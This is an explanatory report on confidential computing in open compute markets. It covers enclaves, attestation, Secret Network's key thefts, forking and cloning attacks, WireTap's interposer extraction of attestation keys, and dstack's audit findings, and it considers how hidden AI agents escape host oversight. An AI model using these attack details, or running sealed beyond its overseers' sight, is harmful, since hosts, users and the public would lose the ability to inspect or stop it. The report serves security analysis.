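# Confidential computing on permissionless networks: hosts that cannot see what they run, and what this means for harmful AI agents

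## How enclaves, attestation and open compute networks work

Confidential computing is a family of hardware techniques for running a program on somebody else's computer without whoever controls that computer being able to read or alter the program. Ordinary encryption protects files on a disk and messages on a network. It does little for data in use, because a processor has to work on unencrypted data, which whoever controls the machine can normally read in memory. With confidential computing, the processor encrypts the program's memory and blocks the machine's other software from accessing it. Cloud companies such as Microsoft and Google sell this. Some blockchain projects have also built it into open markets for computing power, where strangers rent machines to one another. Some developers now use these markets to run AI agents, which are programs in which a language model carries out a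 task by using tools, accounts and sometimes money.

In every such rental, the *host* is the person or firm that physically controls the machine. The *deployer* is the person, company or program that launches another program on it.

### What a host can do to a rented program

On an ordinary rented server, the host can do almost anything to the deployer's program. The host runs the hypervisor, the software that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones, and the hypervisor has full access to each of them. The host can therefore dump the program's memory and search it for passwords, read its disk, copy the whole virtual machine and start the copy elsewhere, change the code or data, or stop the program. *Intel TDX Deep Dive* (Fuhry, 2024) lists the people and components that can reach a customer's confidential data on an unprotected machine, including the provider's staff and management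 software, the firmware, the host's operating system and the hypervisor.

A trusted execution environment (TEE), or enclave, removes some of these powers. It is a processor feature with two main properties, as Allen, Anchuri and colleagues explain in their survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026). Isolation prevents even the hypervisor from inspecting or tampering with the computation. Remote attestation provides a statement, signed by the processor, that lets someone on another machine verify which code is running.

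An enclave limits some of the host's powers more than others. A host who dumps the memory gets ciphertext. The disk lies outside the processor, so the enclave protects data there only if the program encrypts it with a key that stays inside the enclave. Even then, the host can delete the encrypted disk or quietly restore an older version. The host can start a second instance of the same program, but that instance starts empty, without any secrets the first one received after launch. The host can also alter the code before launch, but the change will show up in the attestation.

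Security engineers sort such guarantees into confidentiality (outsiders cannot read the data), integrity (they cannot change data or code unnoticed) and availability (the program runs when its user needs it). An enclave aims to provide the first two but does not provide availability. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with Support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi et al., 2026), a review that Google carried out with Intel, notes that Intel leaves availability out of its security objectives because the host can deny the protected machine the resources it needs. A host who suspects that a program is doing harm can therefore always stop it on that machine by switching the machine off or unplugging the network cable, but the enclave hides the evidence on which the host would base that decision.

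### Four kinds of hardware

Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) protect part of an application by setting aside regions of memory called enclaves. Only trusted code inside an enclave can access its contents; the operating system and the server's administrator cannot. Developers have to identify the sensitive code, adapt it and work within the enclave's limits. That effort is worthwhile for a small component that protects keys, but much less so for thousands of virtual servers. In October 2026 Intel announced that it would drop SGX. According to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*, the coming Diamond Rapids server processors will be the last to include it, and Intel will support existing platforms into the early 2030s. LeMagIT's *Processeurs : Intel annonce la fin de son chiffrement historique* (2026) interprets the decision as an implicit admission, after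 nine years, that Intel's rival AMD had made the better choice for hosting companies.

That choice was to protect a whole virtual machine. Intel's version is Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), which SecurityWeek's *Intel Adds TDX to Confidential Computing Portfolio* dates to the launch of the fourth-generation Xeon. TDX encrypts the memory of each confidential virtual machine with a key that the hypervisor cannot use. Existing software runs inside without deep changes, and Antipov (2026), in *Конец эпохи SGX*, lists Microsoft, Google, IBM and Alibaba among the clouds that already offer TDX. The drawback is that a full operating system now sits inside the protected boundary, and a flaw anywhere in it can expose the secrets. Intel's supporting software has also grown. Version 1.5 of the TDX module added 34,862 lines of code, and Swidowski and colleagues found one flaw that let a hypervisor take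 over a protected machine completely and four that leaked the module's confidential memory. Intel has fixed all five. The SGX phase-out may also affect TDX, because an SGX enclave signs TDX's attestations in the design that the Google review describes. Processors without SGX will presumably need another component to do the signing.

AMD's Secure Encrypted Virtualization with Secure Nested Paging (SEV-SNP) also encrypts whole virtual machines and isolates them from the hypervisor. AMD has shipped it in its EPYC server processors since the Milan generation. For a deployer it serves much the same purpose as TDX, and cloud companies offer both. The main difference for what follows is that a separate security processor on AMD's chip signs the attestations, whereas Intel signs them with code that uses the machine's ordinary, encrypted memory.

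Large AI models run mostly on graphics processors (GPUs), which the features above do not cover. Nvidia therefore built a confidential mode into its GPUs, beginning with the Hopper generation. Allen and colleagues date its general release on the H100 to June 2024, and it now extends to the H200 and the later Blackwell chips. The GPU pairs with a confidential virtual machine on an Intel or AMD processor, and the two encrypt the data they send each other. Confidential mode slows a Llama model with 8 billion parameters by under 7% and one with 70 billion by close to zero, since a larger model spends relatively more time computing and less time moving data. Intel is extending TDX to attached devices under the name TDX Connect and, as Antipov reports, is working with Nvidia to align the protections of both kinds of chip.

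### One attestation, step by step

Suppose a deployer wants to run a trading agent on a stranger's TDX machine, and the agent needs the secret key to a cryptocurrency wallet. The deployer cannot put the key in the program's files, because the host handles those files before launch. Attestation lets the deployer send the key after launch instead.

1. The host loads the program. As each page of memory goes in, Intel's module adds its contents to a running cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that comes out entirely different if a single bit of the input changes. When loading ends the module freezes the hash, and only then can the virtual machine start. The frozen value is the *measurement*.
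2. The program, now running, generates a pair of keys. Anyone may use the public key to encrypt a message. The private key, which decrypts it, never leaves the protected memory.
3. The program requests a report from the processor. The report contains the measurement, the platform's configuration, the version numbers of its security components, and a hash of the program's new public key.
4. Intel's signing enclave signs the report with the machine's *attestation key*.
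5. The deployer's own computer checks the result. It follows a chain of certificates from the attestation key up to Intel, which shows that a genuine Intel platform made the signature. It confirms that the security components are recent enough to include the fixes for known flaws. Then it compares the measurement with the value that the deployer calculated from the original files.
6. If everything matches, the deployer encrypts the wallet key with the program's public key and sends it. Only the measured program can decrypt it. If anything fails to match, the deployer sends nothing, and the host has a running program with no secret in it.

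The hash of the public key in step 3 binds the report to the machine that receives the secret. Without it, a host could show the deployer a valid report from one machine and collect the secret on another. *Privacy-Preserving Decentralized AI with Confidential Computing* (Lee, António and Khan, 2024) describes the same binding for a live connection, in which the client checks the attestation while setting up the encrypted channel, before sending any data.

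Intel's certificates authenticate only the hardware. As Swidowski and colleagues stress, the customer must decide whether to trust the measured code with a secret, and a customer can judge only code that is open to inspection. Rezabek, Passerat-Palmbach and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies*. Some clouds insert an extra layer of software beneath the customer's operating system, and Microsoft's was closed for a time, so outsiders could not rebuild it and compare the hash. A measurement also does not show what a program is for, so a program that drafts contracts and one that empties bank accounts both get valid attestations. If a program fetches its instructions after launch, as an AI agent easily can, its initial measurement is the same whatever those instructions are.

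All of this depends on trusting the chipmaker. Allen and colleagues point out that nothing in the protocol would prevent a manufacturer from colluding with a spy agency to issue valid attestations for a fake enclave. The agency could then add its own machine to a network, perhaps without anyone noticing, though the false attestations alone would not decrypt an enclave already running elsewhere.

### Networks that anyone may join

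Anyone can join a permissionless network as a host, or use it as a customer, without approval. These networks usually run on a blockchain, which is a public ledger that many computers keep in agreement, and on smart contracts, which are programs that run on that ledger. A host installs the network's software, registers a machine with a smart contract and earns tokens for the work the machine does. No company vets the host or needs to know the host's name.

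Lee and colleagues, writing about one such network for AI called Atoma, acknowledge that inputs, outputs and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) end up in the memory of machines run by random and possibly dishonest people. Those people could leak data or steal a model without fearing a lawsuit or a loss of reputation. Unlike customers of a large cloud company, customers of an open network have no contract and nobody to sue, so the builders of these networks rely on hardware for the protection a contract would otherwise provide.

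Atoma's design moves part of the attestation onto the ledger. In one variant, each enclave publishes its report and public key there, a verification service checks the report, and a smart contract records the key. Any customer can then look up the key and use it to encrypt a request without special software. But public records can reveal who is using what, and the network needs a way to revoke keys that can no longer be trusted.

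There are serious reasons to use these systems. People ask language models medical and legal questions, and the operator of a conventional service can read them. An enclave also lets a model's owner rent out the model on many machines without handing over the weights, and lets users check that an answer came from the model they paid for. An open network makes censorship harder, because no single firm can cut off a customer or confiscate an account. Trusted computing is already common on Ethereum, one of the largest blockchains, where builders now use it to assemble nearly half of the blocks, according to Allen and colleagues.

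Purely cryptographic methods would avoid trusting the hardware, but they are far too slow for large models. Lee and colleagues reported in 2024 that the leading system for proving a language model's computation correct took 15 minutes for a single step of a 13-billion-parameter model, and so would take at least 25 hours for a short answer of 100 tokens (word fragments). Allen and colleagues report that multi-party computation, which splits a calculation among several machines so that none of them sees the inputs, needs roughly five minutes per token for a 7-billion-parameter model. An overhead of 7% is negligible by comparison, so anyone who wants to run private AI on strangers' machines at a usable speed has little choice but to use enclaves.

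The network also provides some of the availability that an enclave lacks. A host can shut the program down only on its own machine, and another host can restart it if the program has saved its state and keys somewhere the new machine can reach.

### The attacker the chipmakers left out

A threat model for secure hardware lists the attackers the product should withstand. Rezabek and colleagues observe that AMD and Intel both exclude sophisticated physical attacks from theirs, as well as side channels, which are leaks through timing, access patterns and the like. University researchers have read protected memory through a memory interposer, a small circuit between the processor and a memory module. Intel's announcement on that attack, *TEE.fail* (2025), says that the work "does not change" its earlier statement that such attacks are out of scope. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) puts the cost of the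 equipment at under $1,000.

The exclusion reflects an engineering trade-off. The original SGX, for personal computers, kept a tree of checksums over its protected memory so that the processor could detect tampering. That approach does not scale well to servers with terabytes of memory, so Intel and AMD adopted a faster scheme for them, in which the same data written to the same place always produces the same ciphertext. Repeated ciphertexts reveal repeated data, so someone monitoring the memory wires can learn a great deal, although software on the machine gains little.

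Whether enclaves should resist the machine's owner is disputed. In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2025) argues that enclaves are meant to guard against physical access, so it is no defense to say that these attacks require it. Allen and colleagues regard a TEE as fundamentally a software abstraction that people are tempted to rely on more than its design warrants. The chipmakers' documents support Allen and colleagues, but Schneier's view is closer to what customers think they are buying, since they were promised that they need not trust the operator, who has physical access to the servers.

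In a commercial cloud, this gap is tolerable because Microsoft or Google guards the building and has a business to lose. A confidential virtual machine from either is in effect a joint product of the chipmaker and the cloud company. As Rezabek and colleagues emphasize, a standard attestation shows that the code runs on an authentic platform but does not identify who operates it. A remote customer therefore cannot tell whether the machine is in a guarded data center or a spare bedroom, and on a permissionless network a spare bedroom is a real possibility. The network entrusts the machine's contents to whoever operates it, the person the chipmakers left out of their threat model. Some projects now want a signed statement of who has custody of each machine before they admit it.

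The damage can also extend beyond one machine. *TEE Anchor* (2026) notes that SGX and TDX keep the attestation key in main memory, so an attacker who can read that memory can take the key and forge reports. Step 5 above would then succeed for a program that the host can read in full.

With an AI agent as the rented program, all this raises three questions.

An enclave hides a fraudster's instructions from the host as well as it hides a patient's records. The host can still observe some things from outside, such as how much memory and power the machine uses and when it sends traffic. How much these observations help the host recognize a harmful agent is an empirical question.

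A host who breaks an enclave and reads its protected memory might find proof of a crime and report it. A host could also use the same technique to sell customers' secrets, and a forged attestation can draw in new victims who believe that the host cannot see inside the machine.

A host might try to steal from the agent it runs. The agent may hold valuable model weights, keys that control money or accounts, and other people's private information. Some developers have deliberately built agents whose keys no person holds, and for those agents only the enclave prevents the host from taking the funds in the wallet.

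## Secret Network: one master key shared by many hosts' machines

Secret Network is a blockchain whose smart contracts work on encrypted data inside SGX enclaves. It opened in 2020 and is the oldest large network whose hosts run programs they cannot read. These hosts, called validators, process transactions and keep the ledger in agreement. Anyone can read every transaction on an ordinary blockchain, but Secret lets people make payments, exchange messages or control access to files without revealing the contents to validators or the public. *The Forking Way* (Wilde, Gruel et al., 2024) counted 1,105 contracts from 197 accounts on the network in late 2024. These contracts are much simpler than an AI agent, but a validator runs them without being able to read them, as a host would run a rented agent.

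### How a new machine gets the key

A blockchain needs many machines to run the same transactions and arrive at the same result. If the transactions are encrypted, each machine needs a key to decrypt them. Secret Network uses a single secret number, the consensus seed, from which each enclave derives the keys for the whole network.

A new host installs the software, starts the enclave and publishes the enclave's details in a transaction. An enclave already on the network checks the new enclave's attestation, then sends it the seed, encrypted so that only the new enclave can read it. The new enclave seals the seed by storing it on disk, encrypted under a key that the processor derives from a secret in the chip and the enclave's measurement. Only the same program on the same machine can open the file, so the enclave can recover the seed after a restart. Until the fall of 2025, a host could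 join without anyone's approval.

To call a contract, a user's software creates a throwaway pair of keys. It combines the private key with the network's public key and a random number to compute an encryption key for that one message. It then sends the encrypted message with the throwaway public key and the random number, both unencrypted. An enclave combines these two values with the network's private key to compute the same encryption key. Anyone who has the seed can compute the network's private key and do the same for any message ever sent under that seed, because the public ledger keeps all the messages and the values sent with them.

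*Network level*, a page of Secret Network's documentation, acknowledges that an attacker has more machines to choose from than on networks that restrict access, because any validator or full node (a machine that keeps a complete copy of the chain) obtains the network's private key. Phala, a rival network, limited the damage an attacker could do by giving an ordinary worker only the keys to the contracts assigned to it and keeping the master key on a smaller group of machines.

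### The theft of 2022

On August 9, 2022, researchers disclosed two flaws in Intel processors, known as xAPIC (or ÆPIC Leak) and MMIO. The first let software read data that the processor should have cleared. To test whether Secret was exposed, a group that included Andrew Miller of the University of Illinois set up a full node on a vulnerable processor, which anyone could do. The node's copy of the chain came with a sealed consensus seed, Blockworks reported, and the group used the flaw to unseal it. They "ended up finding the master decryption key for the whole network," Miller said in The Block's *Secret Network says it resolved risk from Intel hardware vulnerability* (2022). SGX.Fail, a later paper, covers the attack.

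The researchers notified SCRT Labs, which develops Secret, on October 3. According to Secret Network (2022), the company invalidated the credentials for registering new nodes on October 4; the researchers date this freeze to October 5. Vulnerable machines that had already joined stayed on the network until November 2, when an upgrade ejected them and deleted their secrets. A machine with a publicly known flaw could therefore join and collect the seed for eight weeks, and could stay on the network for twelve, with its attestations passing the network's checks throughout.

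Nobody knows whether anyone else had done the same. SCRT Labs was confident that no data had leaked. It used public registrations to count the vulnerable machines that had joined since August and found about 20, including all of the researchers' own. It could tie nearly all the others to known participants. The researchers, quoted by BeInCrypto, replied in effect that nobody could tell whether an earlier attack had taken place, and advised users to reconsider what their past transactions might reveal. Their caution seems better founded, because registrations don't show what owners did with their machines, and a known participant could have unsealed the seed as easily as a stranger. The count also leaves out anyone who knew of the flaw before August.

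SCRT Labs then restricted new nodes to server hardware and began work on seed rotation, which means replacing the seed with a new one. Rotation protects only data written after it, so anyone who copied the old seed can still read everything that users wrote under it. By late 2025 the developers could rotate the seed in any upgrade, but enclaves still had to decrypt older data (Secret Network, 2026). The enclaves presumably hold the old seeds as well, so someone who breaks into a current enclave would also get the network's older data.

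### Two copies of one enclave

A host can also deceive an enclave's users without reading anything inside it. Wilde and colleagues examined 29 designs that combine enclaves with a blockchain and found that five were vulnerable to *forking*, in which a host splits a program's history in two.

The saved file is the weak point, because an enclave can check that a sealed file is genuine but not that it is the newest one. This allows a rollback, in which the host restarts the program with an older file. Suppose a program may spend 100 coins a day and keeps a sealed record of how much remains. After it spends 60, it seals a new record showing 40 left. If the host then restarts it with the older record, the program can spend another 100 coins that day.

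The host can also clone the program by starting a second copy on the same machine and giving both copies the same saved file. SGX derives the same sealing key for both, so both can open the file. Their attestations also match, because a measurement identifies the code and not the particular copy running it. Each copy can now spend 100 coins, and the host decides which requests reach which copy. A defense against rollback does not necessarily stop cloning.

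Wilde and colleagues tried cloning on a local test version of Phala. They ran a contract that stored a single value, false, and started a second worker from the first one's sealed data. Then they cut the second worker off from new blocks. When a user changed the value to true, only the connected worker recorded the change. The researchers sent the next query to the isolated worker, which returned false, and the user could not tell from the reply which copy had produced it. On Ten, another network, each enclave draws a random number, and the one with the lowest number may propose the next batch of transactions. A host who cloned an enclave after paying one registration fee could draw once for each copy.

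The attack on Secret redirected a user's query to a different instance of the same contract, and it needed no second enclave. Anyone may launch another instance of a published contract, and the address of the instance being queried was not encrypted. The researchers launched two counters on Secret's test network, both set to 1, and raised the first to 2. When the user queried the first counter, a program between the user and the node changed the address to that of the second, and the query returned 1 instead of 2. Including the address in the encrypted part of the query would prevent this.

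None of these tricks revealed any secrets, but an older rollback attack on Secret Network did. Wilde and colleagues note that a host could learn the sender, recipient and amount of a private payment by returning an enclave to an earlier state and replaying transactions. The host needed neither the seed nor a flaw in the processor.

### WireTap: reading the memory wires

Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) write in *Poster* that Secret's "graypaper", its technical description of the network, was among the documents that played down physical attacks as work for a laboratory with expensive equipment. Earlier research had put the cost of a setup for tapping memory at about $170,000. In September 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University published WireTap, which tapped memory with a setup costing under $1,000.

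The attack exploits the fact that memory encryption on Intel's servers is *deterministic*: the same value at the same address always turns into the same ciphertext. Imagine a program that stores either "yes" or "no" at two places in memory, with these made-up ciphertexts:

| Value | Ciphertext at address 1000 | Ciphertext at address 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| yes | 8F3A | B05E |
| no | 21C7 | 6D14 |

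An observer on the memory wires who sees the ciphertext 8F3A at address 1000 can't initially tell what it represents. If the observer can get the program to store a known "yes" there, and later a known "no", they can record the ciphertext for each and use those records to read every later answer stored at that address, without knowing the encryption key. The records don't work at address 2000, where the same answers produce different ciphertexts. The method also fails for a long random value, which has too many possibilities to record. The attack therefore requires a secret that the processor handles in small pieces, each with only a few possible values.

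A digital signature is a secret of this kind. SGX signs attestations with a method called ECDSA, which needs a fresh secret number, *k*, for each signature. In the version that Chuang and colleagues describe, from the same group's later work, the processor takes *k* a few bits at a time and uses each group of bits to look up an entry in a small table. With four bits at a time the table would have 16 entries. The attacker builds a dictionary of the table's ciphertexts, matches each looked-up entry against it and so recovers *k* piece by piece. The rest is arithmetic. If *z* is the hash of the signed message, *r* and *s* are the two numbers that make up the signature and *n* is a fixed public number, then the signing key *d* is

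*d* = (*s* × *k* − *z*) / *r* (mod *n*).

Everything on the right except *k* is known, so a single signature is enough.

The researchers built an interposer from second-hand electronics and placed it between the processor and a DDR4 memory module. Keysight (2025) reports that they slowed the memory to 1,333 million transfers per second so that a logic analyzer, which records digital signals, could capture the traffic. They extracted the machine's attestation key within 45 minutes, according to SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*. The machine was fully up to date and still counted as trustworthy in Intel's system.

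The researchers could use that key to sign an attestation for any program, including one that ran outside an enclave. On Secret's test network, their own program passed as a genuine Secret enclave and gained access to confidential data. They also attacked Phala, Crust and IntegriTEE and, according to Secret Network, extracted sensitive data from them. Crust pays hosts to store files, and SecurityWeek reported that a host with the stolen key and a modified enclave could fake proof of storage. IntegriTEE shut down that November, according to OnFinality's *Integritee RPC Endpoints*.

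### What an honest host could see

Two validators with identical machines could thus have had very different views of the network. The one who followed the rules saw which contract each message was for and when it arrived, but not the message's contents or the contract's stored data. That validator could not look inside a contract to find out whether it was being used to launder stolen money. Shutting down the machine would have done little to stop the laundering, because all the other validators ran the same contract.

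A validator who stole the seed could read every contract on the network and all past transactions under that seed. The design offered no way to inspect only one suspicious contract, so a validator who wanted evidence of a single crime had to take the same key as one who wanted to sell everyone's data. Users would probably never have learned of the theft, because an interposer that only reads data changes nothing on the network.

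Secret Network said that WireTap put only privacy at risk and could not affect funds. This is plausible for ordinary accounts, whose owners keep their signing keys on their own devices. It would presumably be false for a contract that kept a wallet key in its encrypted storage, because anyone who could read the storage could spend the money. An AI agent that holds its own keys in an enclave has the same weakness.

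### From open to "semi-permissioned"

Secret Network described WireTap as a vulnerability in Intel's technology, not its own. Intel had already disclaimed responsibility for such attacks, so the network's users were left with the risk.

The company responded quickly with version 1.22 of the software, which stopped admitting new nodes, limited the network to an allowlist of known machines and rotated the seed. Secret Network said the researchers had assured it that they took nothing from the main network, and that it had no evidence of anyone else using the technique. The lack of evidence is weak reassurance, because a good forgery looks like an ordinary registration.

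In its plan for 2026, Secret Network describes version 1.22 as "fully permissioned" and version 1.23 as "semi-permissioned". Under the current rules, given in Secret Network's *Semi-Permissioned Model*, machines in Microsoft's Azure cloud can join freely. Any other machine can join only if an identifier that comes from its processor is on a list built into the enclave program. Azure machines are exempt because Microsoft vouches, through its own attestation service, that they are in its guarded data centers.

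While the network prepared version 1.24, owners of other machines could get onto the list by sending the identifier to SCRT Labs or, as *Upcoming Network Upgrades* explains, by asking the community to vote on it. The vote became a routine part of running a node. When version 1.24.1 retired an older line of Intel processors, a validator called SpaceStake bought a replacement server. Its operator, Nexxarion, posted the new machine's identifier in *New Machine Approval for SpaceStake* and asked the other validators to approve it in proposal 348. The server had already passed Intel's attestation, which would have been enough a few months earlier.

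The list should stop the forgery that WireTap demonstrated. A forged attestation still carries the certificate of the machine whose key signed it, so the forger now needs a machine that is on the list. But a validator can still attach an interposer to its own community-approved server. A month after WireTap, the same group's TEE.fail attack took Secret's master key directly from a single node's enclave, without forging an attestation. Secret Network responded that its existing measures covered the new attack and that physical access is "essentially impossible" in its cloud environments. That may be true of Azure, but a community vote to approve a server establishes only that the other validators trust its owner. Secret Network has since joined an industry effort to verify where machines are located.

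Two other plans would have reduced what an attacker could get by breaking into one machine. One was to split the seed so that no node stored all of it on disk, although the developers conceded that this would not fully protect against physical attacks. The other was to let some nodes run without SGX. These nodes would copy the encrypted results from SGX nodes and never hold the seed, so the network could grow without giving the key to more machines.

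SCRT Labs may not be the one to carry them out. In *$SCRT is Moving to Arbitrum* (2026), the company announced that it would end support for the chain on September 1, 2026, and proposed moving the token to another blockchain. It cited a shrinking pool of developers and a recent theft that exploited a bridge to another network, not the enclaves. It also warned that AI was making old code much easier to attack. A rival proposal, *Secret^3*, set out how the community could keep the chain running. In the discussion beneath it, one participant counted 27 active validators, most of them on cloud servers, and another reported that the whole chain had stopped when the largest one failed.

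Shutting down the chain would not protect its past users. Anyone can keep a copy of the ledger, and a departing validator may still have the sealed seed on an old SGX machine. Whoever unseals the seed could read transactions that users believed no host would ever see.

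## Phala and dstack: renting sealed machines, and checking code by its hash

Secret Network's contracts are small programs written for a single blockchain. Phala, the rival network that kept its master key on a smaller group of machines, now rents out whole confidential virtual machines. Each can run almost any Linux software, including a language model or an AI agent. The rental service, Phala Cloud, runs on open-source software called dstack, whose project page lists Hang Yin, Kevin Wang and Andrew Miller as the original contributors. Miller helped extract Secret's master key in 2022. OpenRouter and NEAR AI, two companies that offer access to language models, use dstack for their private AI services.

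### From SGX workers to data centers

On Phala's older network, people called workers registered their own SGX machines and earned tokens by running contracts on them. dstack needs Intel TDX, which means a recent Xeon server, and running a large model also takes an Nvidia GPU with a confidential mode. Few people have either at home. Phala now offers Nvidia's B200, with 180 gigabytes of memory, from $5.60 an hour in its "us-east" region. The machines are in the data centers of mid-sized hosting firms, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an employee of Ritual, a blockchain project that uses dstack.

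The move made Phala less open. Anyone with a TDX server can still install dstack, but on Phala Cloud the company's scheduler decides which machine gets a customer's program. The essay found that every network to publish a response to the physical attacks of 2025 either already controlled which operators could join or started to do so. The essay still calls dstack a workable choice, but warns that it ties customers to one vendor and that capacity will get tighter as more agents arrive.

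### One deployment, step by step

Suppose a deployer wants to run an agent that compares electricity tariffs and switches households to cheaper ones. The agent needs a secret key for an energy company's website.

The deployer first packs the agent and the libraries it needs into a bundle called a *container image*, then uploads it to a registry from which other machines can download it. A short text file lists the images to run and the commands that start them. dstack puts this file into a larger one, the manifest, which also contains any script to run before launch, the names of the secret settings, and whether logs are public. The hash of the manifest is the *compose hash*, and Phala's *Understanding Onchain KMS* explains that changing any field changes the hash.

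The host can read the manifest, because the file sits in a shared folder on the host's disk until the virtual machine starts. The host learns from it which images the agent uses, and can download and examine any that are public. It also learns that a setting called, say, ENERGY_KEY exists, but not the key itself, which the deployer's computer encrypts before sending. zkSecurity's *Audit of dstack* (2025) pointed out that the host can still replace the encrypted value with one of its own, since anyone can obtain the public key used to encrypt it. The host can do this only for settings listed in the manifest. Phala responded with a security guide and a plan to authenticate the values.

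Next, the host starts the virtual machine. It chooses the processor and memory and supplies the firmware, the kernel and the rest of the operating system. It could supply altered versions, but each component measures the next one before passing control to it. TDX stores the results in registers that software can add to but not reset. Each new entry changes a register as follows:

new value = hash(old value, new entry)

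A component that loads later cannot erase the record of an earlier one, because it would have to find different entries that produce the same final value. Separate registers cover the firmware, the virtual hardware, the kernel and the operating system, and one more records the compose hash. Some files are not recorded, including the one in which the host gives the machine the address of the key service. zkSecurity listed this as a low-severity flaw, and the developers explained why they thought those files did not need to be measured.

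At this point the agent's code is in place but the machine holds none of the deployer's secrets. It now asks dstack's key management service for them. The service runs in an enclave of its own and makes three checks:

1. It verifies Intel's signature on the machine's attestation.
2. It looks up the compose hash in a smart contract that lists the code versions allowed for this application.
3. It looks up the machine's identity in the same contract, unless the contract allows any machine.

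If everything matches, the service sends the keys over an encrypted connection. The host relays these messages and can block them but cannot read them.

The virtual machine uses the keys to unlock its disk and decrypt ENERGY_KEY, then downloads the container and starts the agent. From then on, the host sees only ciphertext in memory and on disk, and visitors reach the agent through a gateway that also runs in an enclave. However, the 2025 audit found that dstack by default showed the host everything a container wrote to its log. Even an honest host could therefore have followed the work of an agent that logged each step of its reasoning, which the hardware was supposed to prevent. Phala said it planned to turn this off in production versions.

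The host can shut the machine down at any time. Phala's *Terms and Conditions of Use* also let the company suspend a customer without notice and remove material that breaks the law or may cause harm. Phala would have to rely on complaints or other outside evidence to use that right. A shutdown accomplishes less than it would with sealed SGX files, because dstack ties its keys to the application rather than to one processor. A deployer with a backup can add another machine to the contract and continue there.

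### One root key again

The key service derives every application's keys from one root key. In outline:

application key = derive(root key, application ID)

disk key = derive(root key, application ID, instance ID)

An application cannot work out the root key from its own key, but anyone with the root key can recompute every application's keys, as with Secret Network's consensus seed. In the simpler version that *Dstack* (Zhou, Wang and Yin, 2025) describes, the first machine in the key service generates the root key and copies it to the others after checking their attestations. The service keeps running as long as one machine survives, but a host that breaks into any of them gets the root key.

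Zhou and colleagues also describe a version that splits the root key using Shamir's secret sharing, in which the key is one point on a curve and each machine holds a different point. If three machines are needed to recover the key, the curve is a parabola. Three points determine a parabola, but infinitely many parabolas pass through any two, so two points reveal nothing about the key and a host would have to break into three machines. But Phala's *Threat Model and Security Guarantees*, which covers dstack on Google's and Amazon's clouds, still calls the root key a single point of trust and lists splitting it as a future plan.

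Zhou and colleagues say that dstack, unlike earlier networks such as Secret, was designed on the assumption that enclaves will sometimes fail. The key service can replace its root key and allow a handover period in which applications re-encrypt their data. As with Secret's seed rotation, this doesn't protect data that an intruder has already copied. dstack leaves protection against rollback to each developer, who can add a counter to the saved data and check that it never goes down.

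In 2025, two zkSecurity consultants spent about three weeks auditing selected parts of dstack and reported 14 findings. The one high-severity finding was that dstack had built its firmware in a configuration that trusted the host's hypervisor. Phala switched to the configuration designed for an untrusted host. The key service was outside the audit's scope, so the audit did not settle how well the service works, though one finding involved it.

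In the test setup described in dstack's instructions, the key service never checked the compose hash against a list, so an application received its original keys no matter how much its manifest had changed. A host could wait until a deployer had stored secrets on the machine, add a few lines to the script that runs before launch, and restart. The altered script would run with full privileges inside the virtual machine, receive the genuine keys and send them to the host. The hardware would have worked correctly, and the new hash would have appeared in the attestation, unchecked. Deployments that use the smart contract do check the hash, so the flaw mainly threatened people who followed the instructions without adding the contract. Phala responded by extending the documentation, and zkSecurity recommended a separate audit of the key service.

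The auditors also found that dstack's software for checking attestations ignored Intel's list of revoked certificates, some of which Intel had revoked because an attestation key had leaked. Phala added a check against the list. This check cannot catch a key if Intel does not know it has leaked, and a few months later the TEE.fail attack forged attestations that dstack accepted.

### How other networks compare

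Chutes, a computing platform on the Bittensor blockchain, is more open to independent hosts than Phala Cloud. Its hosts, called miners, own the GPU servers. Timon Agar's *I built an open-source TEE stack for confidential GPU compute* describes how Chutes keeps miners out of the programs they run. A miner's virtual machine can open its main disk only after sending an attestation to Chutes, which holds the passphrase. The machine then accepts only container images signed by Chutes' own build system. Miners cannot open a command line inside a running container. They can read some logs from public workloads while the program warms up, but none from private workloads.

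Agar's claim that Chutes has largely removed itself from the parties a user must trust seems premature. Chutes signs the images and holds the passphrase. It has published its source code but, by Agar's account, was still working on reproducible builds, which outsiders need to confirm that the published code is what runs.

Confidential computing slows a single GPU only slightly, but there are also limits on using several together. On Nvidia's Hopper generation, eight GPUs can share one confidential virtual machine, but the data sent between them over Nvidia's fast links is unencrypted, though an attacker would have to tap the circuit board to read it. The Blackwell generation encrypts those links. Agar found that on servers without the links, encrypted transfers were too slow to split one model across several GPUs, so each model has to fit on a single GPU.

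Other networks made different choices about what to trust. Marlin Oyster uses Amazon's Nitro enclaves, so its hosts rent their machines from Amazon. Darkbloom, from Eigen Labs, runs models on people's Macs. It stores its keys in Apple's security chip but relies on the operating system to stop the Mac's owner from accessing the model's memory. The Ritual employee's essay compares that barrier to a hardened Linux container, which gives much weaker protection than encrypted memory. Telegram's Cocoon and the Oasis network's ROFL also run programs in enclaves on machines that other people operate.

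| Network | Hardware | Who may host | Is the GPU protected? | Who can stop a workload? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phala Cloud | Intel TDX, Nvidia confidential GPUs | Data centers that Phala uses | Yes, on confidential GPU machines | The data center, Phala, the deployer |
| Chutes | Intel TDX, Nvidia confidential GPUs | Independent miners whose machines pass attestation | Yes | The miner; Chutes, by withholding the disk passphrase at the next restart |
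| Marlin Oyster | Amazon Nitro | Operators who rent from Amazon | No | The operator, Amazon |
| Darkbloom | Apple Silicon Macs | Mac owners whose devices pass Apple's attestation | By the operating system only | The Mac's owner; presumably Eigen Labs, which runs the central coordinator |

Phala's documentation describes Nitro's memory as encrypted, but the essay says it is not. Either way, Amazon controls the building and signs the attestation, so the customer has to trust Amazon.

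### Whose list is it?

A common argument is that nobody needs to see inside a running machine, because a host or network could examine code before it runs, approve its hash and refuse everything else.

dstack already refuses code whose hash is not on a list, but the deployer writes the list. The contract's owner decides which hashes it contains, and the first owner is the wallet that launched the application. This arrangement protects the application's users from a host who tampers with the code. If the deployer hands the contract to a multisignature wallet, which acts only when several people sign, it also protects users from a single rogue developer. Lit Protocol, for instance, publishes commands with which anyone can confirm that such a wallet controls the list for its live service. None of this protects the public from the deployer. A fraudster who launches an agent approves its hash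 with the same click.

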